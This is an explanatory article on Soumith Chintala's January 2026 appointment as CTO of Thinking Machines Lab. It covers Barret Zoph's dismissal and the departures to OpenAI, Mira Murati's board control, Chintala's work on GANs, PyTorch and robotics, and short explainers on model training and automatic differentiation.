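# Soumith Chintala's appointment as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines Lab

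## What was Thinking Machines Lab when it changed its chief technology officer?

On 14 January 2026, Mira Murati, chief executive of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, replaced its chief technology officer (CTO), Barret Zoph, with Soumith Chintala. Chintala was an engineer who had co-created PyTorch, the open-source software in which most AI models are built. Murati announced his appointment and Zoph's exit in a post on X, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026).

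The company was young and had released very little for its valuation. Murati, formerly CTO of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced it in February 2025. By January 2026 it had roughly 100 employees, according to Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines*, a partial repost of a New York Times article. It had raised about $2 billion. Its only product was Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' models, and it had no model of its own. Madhyamam's *Mira Murati loses three co-founders to OpenAI, Soumith Chintala named CTO* noted that Chintala already worked there as a member of technical staff. AI companies commonly give that title to researchers and engineers of any seniority, so it reveals little about his standing there.

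### How a model gets from raw text to a user

A language model that an insurance company will one day use to sort claims begins as a neural network. This is a very large arithmetic formula whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights are random at first, so the output is gibberish.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A training program feeds the network a vast amount of text and has it predict each next word, or more precisely each next fragment of a word. Suppose a passage begins "hail broke the" and the next word is "window", to which the network had given a probability of 2%. The program calculates which way to shift each weight to make "window" slightly more likely, then adjusts all the weights by a small amount. Over trillions of such predictions, the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because these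 improve its predictions.

The resulting model is good at continuing text but not yet much use to an insurer. It may well respond to a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. Post-training fixes this. Engineers train the model further on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. Most of the manner that users would recognise in the model comes from post-training.

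The insurer now has a capable general-purpose model with no information about its policies. It can train the finished model further on, say, ten thousand old claims and the decisions its staff reached. Training a finished model further for a particular task or user is called fine-tuning. The arithmetic is much the same as before, but a customer can do it with a tiny fraction of the data and computing power.

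How freely the insurer can do so depends on who holds the weights. If the developer keeps them on its own servers, the insurer can send questions and use whatever fine-tuning service the developer sells. If the weights are open for anyone to download, the insurer can run the model on its own machines, retrain it and keep the result whatever happens to the developer. Businesses that want to spend less on AI and adapt it to their own needs are increasingly turning to open-weight models, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

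Open source is an older and stricter term for software whose licence lets anyone read, change and share the code. PyTorch is open source in this sense. An open-weight model may not be. The insurer can alter the model's behaviour by training it further, but if the data and code that produced the weights stay private, outsiders cannot repeat the original training. News reports often use the two terms interchangeably.

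All of these stages run on infrastructure, meaning the chips, the clusters engineers build from them, and the software that keeps them working together. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which was more than a single AI chip could hold in January 2026, and training the model takes several times as much memory as storing it. The software therefore has to split the model across many chips, keep the parts synchronised and recover when a chip fails. Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab* reports that when teams tried this on their own, hardware errors or synchronisation bugs stopped fine-tuning jobs midway, and the teams lost data and had to start again.

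### Founders and plans

Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and began raising money less than a month later. Sources close to her said there was no clear product vision at that early stage and that she was focused on recruiting researchers, especially from OpenAI. Goldman (2025) reported in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup* that she had a staff of 29 by the launch on 18 February 2025, and identified at least seven of them as former OpenAI employees. Contrary Research gives a much higher count, 20 of roughly 30.

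All six founders had worked at OpenAI, and between them they covered most of the stages in the insurer's example. Besides Murati they were:

- Barret Zoph, formerly a vice president of research at OpenAI working on post-training, who became CTO.
- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT. He came by way of a few months at Anthropic, a rival lab, and became chief scientist.
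- Lilian Weng, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research for safety, according to The Org's *Lilian Weng*.
- Luke Metz, a former OpenAI research scientist with a background in training infrastructure and evaluation.
- Andrew Tulloch, who had spent eleven years at Meta on machine-learning systems, mostly with PyTorch, before working on the pretraining of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, according to The Org's *Andrew Tulloch*.

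Murati's company said it aimed to make AI systems "more widely understood, customizable and generally capable". It distinguished itself from labs pursuing full autonomy by promising systems that work alongside people. It also planned to train multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

Infrastructure was part of Thinking Machines Lab's launch plan before Chintala joined. On its website, the company called infrastructure quality "a top priority" because researchers' productivity depends heavily on how reliable, efficient and easy to use their systems are. By July 2025, it was advertising for a core infrastructure team to run supercomputing clusters and keep services up under heavy load. The same page, about four months before Chintala's arrival, listed PyTorch among the open-source projects that the company's staff had helped to create.

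The other is openness. The founders promised to publish technical blog posts, papers and code frequently, saying that sharing work would benefit the public and improve their own research culture. They did not promise to give away models, and Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) pointed out at the time that openness did not necessarily mean open-source models. So a later emphasis on infrastructure or shared research is weak evidence by itself of Chintala's influence. A decision to release weights would be somewhat better evidence, since the founders had left that question open.

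### Money and control

In July 2025 the company announced that it had raised about $2 billion in its seed round, the first substantial investment in a start-up, at a valuation of $12 billion. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco, Jane Street and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD also invested, according to DealStreetAsia's *No revenue, no product but AI startup Thinking Machines valued at $12b*. Some reports give the valuation as $10 billion, which Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) specified was the value before the investment. The $12 billion figure includes the new cash. It was the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history, and the company had no revenue or product at the time.

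Murati obtained unusual terms along with the money. While the round was still open, The Information reported, citing documents shared with potential investors, that her vote on the board would equal the votes of all the other directors combined, plus one. On a board with four other directors, she would have five votes to their four, and adding directors would not let them outvote her. The Information said this gave her an effective veto over decisions such as accepting an offer for the company, firing executives and approving their pay.

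Garfinkle (2025), in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals*, relayed from the same reporting that the founding team was also to receive shares with 100 times the votes of ordinary ones. The extra votes apply when shareholders vote, not when the board does. At that ratio, founders who held 1% of all shares would have 100 votes for every 99 held by everyone else.

Investors disagreed about the board arrangement. Greg Sands of Costanoa Ventures, who had seen only one other example in 25 years, considered it a governance innovation that stops investors from gradually taking over a board as they gain seats in successive funding rounds. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures told Garfinkle that it "invalidates the core function of the board", because the other directors lose real say in major decisions. Okike seems right about what the clause does. This matters more because the company is a public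 benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against returns to shareholders. If one director always wins the vote, that director alone decides how to balance the two.

These terms help to explain the events of January 2026. The chief executive of almost any start-up can choose a CTO, but in most companies a board that disliked the choice could overrule it or remove the chief executive. If the final terms matched those in the documents, Murati could dismiss one founder and promote a recent recruit on the same day, and her fellow directors could neither overrule her nor remove her without her consent.

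### The company at the start of January 2026

Five of the six founders were still at the company. Tulloch had left for Meta in October 2025, a move that a company spokesperson attributed to personal reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had earlier offered to buy the company, and when Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its employees, according to a Reuters summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The package for Tulloch was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that figure "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Tulloch had the longest record of any of the founders in machine-learning systems, the field in which Chintala had made his name.

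When Thinking Machines Lab changed its CTO in January, it had one product, some research papers and blog posts on training methods, and no publicly released model of its own. The product was Tinker, a customisation service released in October as a tightly controlled test version and opened without a waiting list in December. The company was nevertheless in talks to raise more money at a valuation of $50 billion, more than four times the figure of the previous summer. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that the company had given no hint of when it would have a widely available model or begin to earn revenue. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had not released a model either. Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to *Murati’s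 Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026).

The CTO is responsible for a company's technical work, which at an AI company usually means managing the engineers, the chips and software they depend on, and the long process of turning research into a model that customers can use. A chief scientist is responsible for the research itself, and decides which questions to pursue, which methods to trust and which results are good enough to build on. In the insurer's example, a chief scientist might decide that a new form of reinforcement learning deserves a trial, and a CTO would have to make it run reliably on several thousand chips. The CTO's task is a heavy burden for a young lab, which may have to get more out of each chip because it has fewer of them. Kahn and Goldman noted that the established companies had spent billions on data centres and were priority customers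 for Nvidia, while newer ones might struggle to get enough chips for their research.

The division between the two posts varies by company. As CTO of OpenAI, Murati oversaw the development of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E and helped form the partnership with Microsoft that supplied much of the company's cloud computing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines Lab* (2025). At Thinking Machines Lab, she gave the same title first to a post-training researcher and then to someone who built software frameworks.

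The CTO also did not have final say over technical decisions. According to Contrary Research, in the week Zoph was dismissed, he, Metz and the researcher Sam Schoenholz reportedly proposed that Murati give Zoph that authority. Chintala took the post under Murati, who had been CTO of OpenAI, and alongside Schulman, who remained chief scientist. Either of them could have shaped any technical choice the company made afterwards.

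## Why did the post fall vacant in January 2026?

Murati dismissed Zoph on 14 January 2026, two days after he and two colleagues complained to her about the company's direction. Within an hour of her public announcement, OpenAI said it had hired all three. The two companies gave different explanations, and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people close to one side or the other.

### From Monday to Wednesday

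On Monday 12 January, the researcher Sam Schoenholz asked Murati to join a meeting with Zoph and Metz, two of her co-founders. The New York Times reported this on 22 January in an article that Infinity Compliance partly reposted.

The three men told Murati that they were unhappy and proposed that Zoph should have the final say over technical decisions. That would presumably have put him above Schulman, the chief scientist, and Murati on technical questions. She answered that she was dissatisfied with Zoph's productivity in recent months, according to Contrary Research. According to OpenAI, Zoph also told her that day that he was considering leaving.

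Contrary Research reports that as early as October 2025, soon after Tulloch left for Meta, Zoph by his own account contacted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about returning. Before the January meeting, he, Metz and Schoenholz had also been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving as a group. They therefore had other jobs in prospect when they made their proposal, which may have been a sincere last attempt to stay or a formality before leaving. If the board terms shown to investors in 2025 were in force, the three had nobody to appeal to once Murati refused.

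On Wednesday, Murati told an all-staff meeting that she had fired Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz resigned by Slack message during the meeting. This caught Murati off guard, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which summarised reporting by The Information.

Murati announced on X at 4:13 pm that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Chintala would be the new CTO. At 5:11 pm, Fidji Simo announced that Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were joining OpenAI, where she was chief executive of applications. (The times appear to be Californian, since Bloomberg Law published the story at 1:32 am UTC, or 5:32 pm in San Francisco.) Simo wrote that the hiring had "been in the works for several weeks". Zoph would report to her, and the other two to him.

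Murati therefore settled on a successor within two days of the meeting, unless she had been thinking about replacing Zoph for longer.

### Two accounts of the dismissal

Murati gave no public reason. An unnamed person familiar with events told The Information that the reason she had given staff was "unethical conduct". The technology publication Core Memory reported the same phrase.

Other reports gave more specific reasons, but these differ. Wired reported an allegation that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors. The magazine could not verify this, and Zoph did not respond to its request for comment. The Decoder relayed two reasons, poor performance and talking to competitors. Contrary Research traces the rift to the summer of 2025, when Murati reportedly confronted Zoph about a relationship with a colleague that he had at first denied. Unnamed executives at the company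 said that his performance dropped after he returned from leave that July.

These charges differ greatly in seriousness. Poor performance is not an ethical matter. Talking to a rival about a job is common in Silicon Valley, though it is awkward when a CTO does it together with colleagues. Passing confidential information to a rival could be grounds for a lawsuit.

Simo gave OpenAI's account in a memo to its staff that Wednesday. She wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was considering leaving, and that Murati had fired him on Wednesday. She acknowledged the talk of "unethical reasons" and added, "We do not share these concerns." Kahn and Goldman quoted the memo from a Bloomberg report. The journalist Alex Heath saw the memo himself and described it in the same terms in Sources' *Thinking Machines is nothing without its people*. Neither Zoph nor either company commented on the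 record to Kahn and Goldman.

Both sides had reasons to tell the story as they did. Murati was trying to raise money, and investors would probably rather hear that a company had dismissed its CTO for misconduct than that a competitor had hired him away. Simo had just put Murati's former CTO in charge of two other new recruits.

Simo's account nevertheless supports part of Murati's. If the hiring had been under way for weeks, Zoph had been negotiating with a competitor during that time while he was CTO of Thinking Machines Lab. This is about as well established as anything in the affair. The claim about confidential information is less well established, and Simo's memo does little to settle it, because OpenAI might have investigated the allegation and found nothing, or might have decided that it did not matter.

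The dates do not establish Murati's motive either. She may have fired Zoph because he was about to leave, as Simo's sequence of events implies. She could equally have learned on Monday, or by Wednesday, how far the talks with OpenAI had gone, and fired him because she regarded them as a breach of trust.

Most likely, Zoph was already leaving and Murati chose the day. If so, she would have needed a new CTO within weeks whatever she did. There is no evidence in the reporting that she removed him to put an infrastructure engineer in charge, so the vacancy is weak evidence of where she wanted to take the company's technology.

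### Products, funding and Meta

The New York Times reported that the three men had become deeply unhappy with the company's direction in less than a year, while it lagged behind OpenAI and other rivals in releasing products and struggled to raise money.

People close to the company likewise told Heath that it lacked a clear product or business strategy. Heath also wrote that it had not been training its own foundation model (a large general-purpose model) during a year in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all made significant gains. For people who had worked on ChatGPT, this would have been a marked change of pace. The Decoder reported, however, that the company planned to release a consumer voice assistant and its own models later in 2026.

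A former OpenAI researcher in touch with employees told Kahn and Goldman that there had been "some frustrations" over the lack of clarity about products, but that these problems "have been resolved more recently". It is therefore hard to know how much they still mattered in January. They may have mattered more to the three who left than to those who stayed.

Murati was in talks to raise money at a $50 billion valuation by November 2025, but Contrary Research noted at the end of January that nothing was final. Heath's sources said the company had been struggling for a couple of months to complete the round. Because the company had so little to sell, it was asking investors to bet mostly on its staff.

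This made the departures especially damaging. Several existing investors told The Information that the announcement was a complete surprise. The three had been unhappy partly because fundraising was slow, and their leaving gave investors another reason to hesitate. The former OpenAI researcher speculated that Simo had seen a chance to hamper the fundraising by hiring away prominent staff. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to want them, since all three had worked there before.

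A possible sale to Meta was another reported source of tension. Contrary Research lists failed acquisition talks in 2025 among the disagreements over direction, while Sources, Heath's newsletter, says that Zuckerberg's approach to Murati did not get far. Neither says what Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz thought of a sale at the time. A few months later they were willing to discuss joining Meta together, which suggests that they may have been more open to a sale than Murati was. This is weak evidence, though, because they could have been willing to work at Meta without wanting to sell it the company.

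### Pay and computing power

Kahn and Goldman looked for explanations that would apply to any young AI lab. Pay is the best-supported explanation. Large technology companies were offering top researchers very large cash packages, reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more at Meta. A start-up could not afford to offer many people that much, even with $2 billion in the bank. It could offer shares instead, but shares in a private company are hard to sell.

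An employee with 0.1% of Thinking Machines Lab would have held shares worth $12 million on paper at the July valuation and about $50 million at the one Murati was seeking, ignoring any new shares issued in the round. The employee could not sell them until somebody was allowed to buy them or the company went public. Google and Meta, by contrast, offered some researchers listed shares that they could sell within months. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, but both had talked about going public within a year or two. The stalled round therefore made rival offers look better, even to staff who did not care about the company's strategy.

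The former OpenAI researcher thought the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise" and said OpenAI was offering some people "insane packages" to return. This is second-hand testimony from an unnamed person, and no report gives the terms that Zoph, Metz or Schoenholz accepted. The proposal on Monday is also some evidence that money was not Zoph's only motive, since someone interested only in pay would have had little reason to ask for authority over technical decisions.

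A shortage of computing power is a weaker explanation. Younger labs may struggle to get enough chips, but Kahn and Goldman pointed out that these labs often have few or no customers, so they can devote most of their chips to research. OpenAI's researchers had to share chips with products used by hundreds of millions of people. Kahn and Goldman cited nobody who said a shortage of chips had driven anyone out of Thinking Machines Lab.

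They also saw a possible clue in the new reporting lines. Zoph would report to Simo, who led OpenAI's product efforts, rather than to Mark Chen, its head of research. This might mean the three wanted to build products and do more applied research than they could at Thinking Machines Lab. That explanation would fit the complaints about slow releases better than it fits Zoph's next move.

### The other departures

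On Thursday 15 January, reports emerged that two more researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving, Guy for OpenAI. That made five departures in two days, four of them to OpenAI. Heath reported that more employees were in talks with OpenAI and that further resignations were likely, but cautioned that the talks were fluid and that it was unclear how many people would leave.

The five people who left were a small share of a staff of roughly 100, but the loss was much heavier among the founders. Tulloch had already gone to Meta, so three of the six founders had left within about four months, leaving Murati, Schulman and Weng. Metz and Tulloch had both worked on training systems, which meant Chintala took over a technical staff that had lost two of its most senior infrastructure people as well as its CTO.

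### Where Zoph and Metz went next

Zoph's second spell at OpenAI lasted about five months. He was responsible for selling AI to businesses, an important job at a company preparing to go public. The Verge reported on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving, and OpenAI confirmed it without giving a reason, according to *Barret Zoph se va otra vez de OpenAI* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web.

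In August Zoph joined Google as a vice president of research, so if he had left Thinking Machines Lab mainly to work on products, he did not do that for long. A Google spokesperson said the company looked forward to him bringing his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the team behind Gemini, its main family of models (凤凰网, *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*, 2026). He had started at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, in 2016.

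Metz left OpenAI the same month for Meta's Superintelligence Labs, where he was to report to Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI work (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). The three had also been negotiating with Meta before they confronted Murati. Fried described Metz as the latest of several leading researchers to move between rival labs during the contest for AI talent. Metz and Zoph each stayed at OpenAI for less than eight months, which makes it harder to attribute their January exits entirely to conditions at Thinking Machines Lab.

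## Who is Soumith Chintala, and why did Murati choose him?

Soumith Chintala worked at Meta for eleven years and led PyTorch for almost eight of them. He had been at Thinking Machines Lab for about two months when Murati made him CTO. She explained the choice in a few words of praise on X, so a fuller account has to draw on his career and the company's situation that week.

### From Hyderabad to Facebook

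Chintala grew up in Hyderabad, in southern India, in a household without a computer, and first used one at a neighbour's house, according to Mohan's *From VIT to Shaping Global AI*, a profile on his old university's blog. He studied information technology at VIT Vellore, in Tamil Nadu, from 2005 to 2009. He first wanted to make 3D visual effects, but he "turned out to be very bad at it", he said in Latent Space's *Open Source AI is AI we can Trust* (2024), a podcast interview from his time at Meta. He also recalled that his only internet access at college was a basic mobile connection.

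Many American universities rejected him before New York University (NYU) accepted him for a master's degree in computer science. There he joined the lab of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. He built models that detected pedestrians, read text in photographs and interpreted depth images, according to MLconf, a machine-learning conference. Before any of his own research became well known, he also worked with LeCun and a colleague to maintain EBLearn, an early software framework for researchers building neural networks.

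After NYU, several AI employers turned him down, and immigration problems forced him to leave the United States briefly. He worked at MuseAmi, where he built music and vision models for mobile devices, until August 2014, when he joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR), the company's open research lab.

Chintala's first three months there were very difficult, and he credited one colleague, Andrew Tulloch, with getting him through them. Tulloch later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. He returned to Meta in October 2025, a month before Chintala left Meta for the lab.

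### Research on image generation

Chintala's most cited research concerns generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early method of generating realistic images. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates how likely each image in a mix of real and generated ones is to be real. Training makes the discriminator's estimates more accurate and pushes the generator towards images that the discriminator rates as real. If neither network gets too far ahead, the generated images become steadily more convincing.

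He co-authored three widely cited papers on the method. One of them, DCGAN, built both networks from convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across a whole picture, so a network that has learned to recognise an edge in one corner can recognise it anywhere. His co-authors on DCGAN were Alec Radford, who later led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, and Luke Metz, who resigned from Thinking Machines Lab on the day Chintala became its CTO.

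Another of the papers, Wasserstein GAN, dealt with a weakness in the contest between the two networks. Suppose, as a drastic simplification, that images differ only in brightness. Every real image has a brightness of 10, and the generator produces images with a brightness of 2. The discriminator soon learns to separate them perfectly. If the generator improved to 8, the discriminator could still do so and would produce the same output. The generator therefore gets almost no indication of which way to change.

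Wasserstein GAN replaces the verdict with a distance, the smallest change that would turn the generated images into the real ones. In the example, the distance is 8 at first and 2 after the improvement. Nobody can calculate it directly for millions of photographs, so the second network, now called a critic, estimates it. The critic scores each image and learns to make the average score of real images as far above that of generated images as possible, under a rule that limits how much the scores of similar images can differ. If the score can rise by at most one point per unit of brightness, the largest possible gap before the improvement is 10 − 2 = 8, which equals the distance. The generator then learns to shrink the gap.

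Conference organiser AI Engineer's profile, *Soumith Chintala*, describes the aim as making training more stable and its progress easier to diagnose. The research addresses a practical problem for anyone who has to keep a training run going.

Chintala later gave up on GANs. On his website, he says he stopped because he couldn't make their training stable. In the podcast, he said the field had become so crowded that somebody else was usually doing the same work, and he could no longer tell whether his own was useful. He added that crowding was part of the reason he did not work directly on large language models, though less than two years later he was CTO of a language-model company.

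### Clusters, software and robots

At FAIR, Chintala also worked with Howard Mansell to build the laboratory's first computing cluster, which his colleagues' research depended on. He created speed tests for image-recognition networks, and Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers used these tests between 2015 and 2017 to optimise their systems.

PyTorch grew out of the same concern with tools. By his own account, Chintala designed and managed it, and at various times also wrote documentation, prepared releases, fixed bugs and handled publicity. He stepped down in 2020 to work on robotics and came back in 2022, when three of the people he had left it with departed.

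He then moved from FAIR to Meta's infrastructure organisation. By July 2023 he was a vice president and fellow, according to Weights & Biases' *Exploring PyTorch and Open-Source Communities*. He told Latent Space that he had not been much involved in the first version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, but had helped the Llama 2 team "a reasonable amount" with its infrastructure.

Robotics remained a part-time interest. In 2024 he was spending every Wednesday afternoon at NYU with the roboticist Lerrel Pinto and his team, working towards a robot that could do the dishes. ML Anthology's list of his peer-reviewed papers includes work with Pinto on robotic touch in 2023 and on operating robots remotely in 2024.

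The best known of these projects is Dobb-E, an open-source system for teaching a robot household tasks. Industrial robots usually repeat one movement in a fixed setting, but every kitchen is different. The team therefore wanted a robot that could learn a new task in a new home from few examples. A person demonstrates the task with inexpensive equipment, and the robot adapts in about twenty minutes. The team tried 109 tasks in ten New York homes, and the robot succeeded 81% of the time.

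That is impressive for twenty minutes of teaching, but a household robot that fails at nearly one attempt in five is not ready for sale. Chintala complained that across the field, robots in demonstrations often needed constant repair, and remarked that nobody would accept a games console that broke every six days. He expected home robots to be five to seven years from commercial use, and thought motors and sensors were holding them back more than AI was. He also acknowledged that a robot that learned from only two or three demonstrations coped less well when conditions changed. A later project, Robot Utility Models, addressed that problem. Its robots opened doors and drawers in homes they had never seen, with a success rate of about 90% and no further training.

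On an older version of his website, Chintala described himself as "not a theoretician" and said he tried to avoid toy problems, even as stand-ins for real ones. He wanted research to lead to applications with obvious benefits. He hoped to build a simulator where the household robot could try out actions before choosing one, and this had drawn him to models that combine vision, speech and text. Thinking Machines Lab also planned to train multimodal models, although no report suggests that his robotics work influenced his hiring.

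In a talk described by AI Engineer, he also argued that a personal agent needs access to its owner's messages, email, calendar and finances, because an assistant that sees only some of this information can be dangerously misleading. He preferred to run the agent on a small computer at home for privacy, and thought it should ask for approval before an expensive purchase or any other action where a mistake could have serious consequences. His views were close to Murati's stated aim of building AI that works alongside people, but many others in the industry held similar ones.

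### Why he left Meta

Chintala announced his departure from Meta on 6 November 2025. Chintala (2025) wrote in *Leaving Meta and PyTorch*, "I don't want to be doing PyTorch forever." He did not want to spend decades on one project, as Guido van Rossum and Linus Torvalds had after creating the Python programming language and the Linux operating system.

He had begun planning his exit with his manager a year earlier, around the time his daughter was born. By August 2025, while on parental leave, he had concluded that the team could manage without him. The team was solving difficult technical and organisational problems without his help, and the parts of the project that had worried him were improving. He contrasted this with his earlier absence, when he had to come back.

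Chintala wanted his next job to be "something small", new and uncomfortable. He could have moved to another post inside Meta, but thought he would regret never trying anything else. He admitted he was giving up a lot of influence, since every major AI company and hardware vendor would take his calls.

Chintala doesn't complain about Meta in the post, though people rarely complain in farewell messages. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, commenters guessed that he might be tired of working at a large company or of its growing emphasis on language models. None of them offered evidence, and someone tired of language models probably wouldn't have chosen Thinking Machines Lab. The long planning makes his own explanation the most convincing one available.

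Two commenters who said they had worked with Chintala praised him warmly. One called him a "talent magnet" and said he had done more to make a project independent of its founder than any other well-known technology leader the commenter had worked with. These tributes were anonymous and written on the day of a farewell, so they are weak evidence of how well he manages, but they describe abilities that a company losing its senior staff would want in a CTO.

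He kept some ties to PyTorch (2019), whose published list of maintainers still named him as the project's lead on 13 January 2026, the day before Murati promoted him.

The farewell post did not name his next employer. On 19 November, LatestLY's *Soumith Chintala Joins Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* reported that Murati had hired him, and Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* also dates the move to November. He therefore worked there for at least eight weeks, and probably no more than ten, before his promotion. Thinking Machines Lab was small by Meta's standards.

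### What is known about the choice

Murati's announcement, as reproduced by New India Abroad, called Chintala "a brilliant and seasoned leader" who had contributed to AI for more than a decade and had been "a major contributor to our team". She is not known to have given any other reason for choosing him, and she did not mention infrastructure, PyTorch or open source. Chintala does not appear to have explained the decision publicly either.

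The dates, Chintala's previous jobs and Schulman's continued role as chief scientist are documented, but the rest is inference. Murati named Chintala two days after Zoph's complaint. Companies usually take months to recruit a senior executive from outside, so unless she had started looking much earlier, Murati had to promote somebody who already worked for her.

Murati had few obvious candidates, since Tulloch and Metz had left. Schulman could have taken the post, but the company would have needed a new chief scientist in the same week. Weng had led safety research at OpenAI, which is quite different from running clusters and engineering teams. Murati had been CTO of OpenAI and could have done the job herself, but she was running the company and trying to raise money. Chintala had run a far larger engineering effort than Thinking Machines Lab's and was free to take on the work.

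Murati may have had Chintala in mind for longer, but no report says she hired him as a possible replacement for Zoph. Tulloch's departure is a simpler explanation, because it had left the company without its most experienced PyTorch engineer. The timing also suited Chintala, who had spent a year preparing to leave Meta.

His management experience fits Murati's phrase "seasoned leader", but it is easy to overstate. He wrote that he had turned PyTorch into a coherent product "with hundreds of people". Many of them were volunteers or worked for other companies, so they did not all report to him. On his older website, he mentioned leading large organisations but gave no numbers. Even on a cautious reading, he had coordinated more people than Thinking Machines Lab employed.

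Chintala had been at the company for two months, so Murati had seen how he worked and her staff knew him. That was too short a time for outsiders to check the claim that he had been a major contributor. An unfamiliar executive might also have unsettled employees who had just watched two colleagues resign during a meeting. Investors were hesitating over a new funding round, and it presumably helped that many of them would recognise the name of PyTorch's co-creator.

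The appointment looks mostly practical, because Murati needed a credible technical manager immediately and already had one on staff. She may also have had a strategic motive, since she had chosen to recruit an infrastructure specialist. But she had so few candidates that her choice is weak evidence of a plan to change the company's technical direction.

### Chintala and Zoph

American coverage of that week was mostly about the people who had left. Bloomberg Law gave the appointment half a sentence, and Kahn and Goldman, writing two days later about the struggle for AI talent, did not mention Chintala. Indian outlets covered him more, largely as a local success story, and Infinity Compliance's *Who is Soumith Chintala, VIT graduate appointed CTO of Thinking Machines Lab?* is typical. Hardly anyone asked what the change might mean for the company's models.

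Zoph's expertise was in post-training and Chintala's in infrastructure. If the insurer's model approved too many doubtful claims, a post-training specialist might discover that the scoring rule rewarded quick approvals, change it and retrain the model. If the chips in a training run spent half their time waiting for data from one another, an engineer with Chintala's background would reorganise the work to keep them busy. The insurer would notice the better scoring rule in the model's decisions, but would notice the better use of chips only indirectly, through a lower price or an earlier release.

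A sceptic in January 2026 could therefore argue that the company had lost people who knew how to shape a model's behaviour and had promoted someone who builds the infrastructure models run on. Users would judge its first model largely by the quality of its post-training. Chintala's record partly supported this argument. He had said in 2024 that he did not work directly on language models, and his part in Llama 2 was helping with infrastructure. His best-known models generated images, using a method he had since abandoned.

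The sceptic's case is weaker than it looks, mainly because after Zoph left, the company still had Schulman, a senior post-training specialist who had led reinforcement learning for ChatGPT and was at least as well known. The sceptic also overlooks the departures of Metz and Tulloch, which had left the company short of people who build the underlying systems. Tinker depended on such people because its customers paid the company to run the training infrastructure for them.

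The company released Inkling six months later, so it could still take a model through post-training, but losing Zoph may still have hurt it. Axios reported that the final phase of training used data generated by other developers' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. A sceptic might see this as a sign of lost expertise, though a young lab with a full team could sensibly have done the same to save time.

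The profiles by AI Engineer and Mohan describe Chintala as CTO, but they are undated, so they do not establish that he still held the post in December 2026.

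## How does PyTorch work, and what does it show about how Chintala builds?

PyTorch is a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks. Without such a library, an engineer would have to program the graphics chips directly, work out with calculus how each weight affects the model's errors, and write the code that adjusts the weights. A short PyTorch program in Python, the main language of AI research, does all of this. The project is the best available evidence of how Chintala builds, although other people designed much of it.

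### What a framework does

A framework stores numbers in arrays called tensors. The brightness values of a photograph form one array, and the weights in one layer of a network form another. Running a network mostly means multiplying and adding these arrays. Graphics chips do this quickly because they can apply one operation to thousands of numbers at once.

When a researcher runs a line of code that multiplies two arrays, PyTorch launches a kernel, a small program that does the multiplication on the chip. Python is slow, but it only has to put the kernels in a queue. Paszke, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *PyTorch*, traced the first few operations of an image-recognition network and found that the chip took about three times as long to do the work as the main processor took to queue it. The chip was therefore almost always busy, and Python's slowness caused very little delay.

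Training also requires a gradient for every weight, which is a number that gives how fast the model's error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. PyTorch calculates gradients by automatic differentiation, and another component, the optimiser, uses them to adjust the weights.

### A calculation forwards and backwards

Suppose an entire model consists of the formula y = (wx + b)², where x is the input, w and b are the weights, and y is the error that training should reduce. With w = 3, x = 2 and b = 1, PyTorch carries out three operations and records each one as it runs:

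1. Multiply: p = w × x = 6
2. Add: s = p + b = 7
3. Square: y = s² = 49

When the researcher asks for the gradients, PyTorch walks back through this record from the last operation to the first. It has a rule from calculus for each kind of operation:

1. Square: the slope of s² is 2s, so y changes at a rate of 14 for each unit of s.
2. Add: s rises one for one with b and with p, so the rate is 14 for each of them. The gradient for b is therefore 14.
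3. Multiply: p rises by x, which is 2, for each unit of w. The gradient for w is 14 × 2 = 28.

A small change in w confirms the result. If w rises from 3 to 3.01, s becomes 7.02 and y becomes about 49.28. The increase in y is about 0.28, which is 28 times the change in w.

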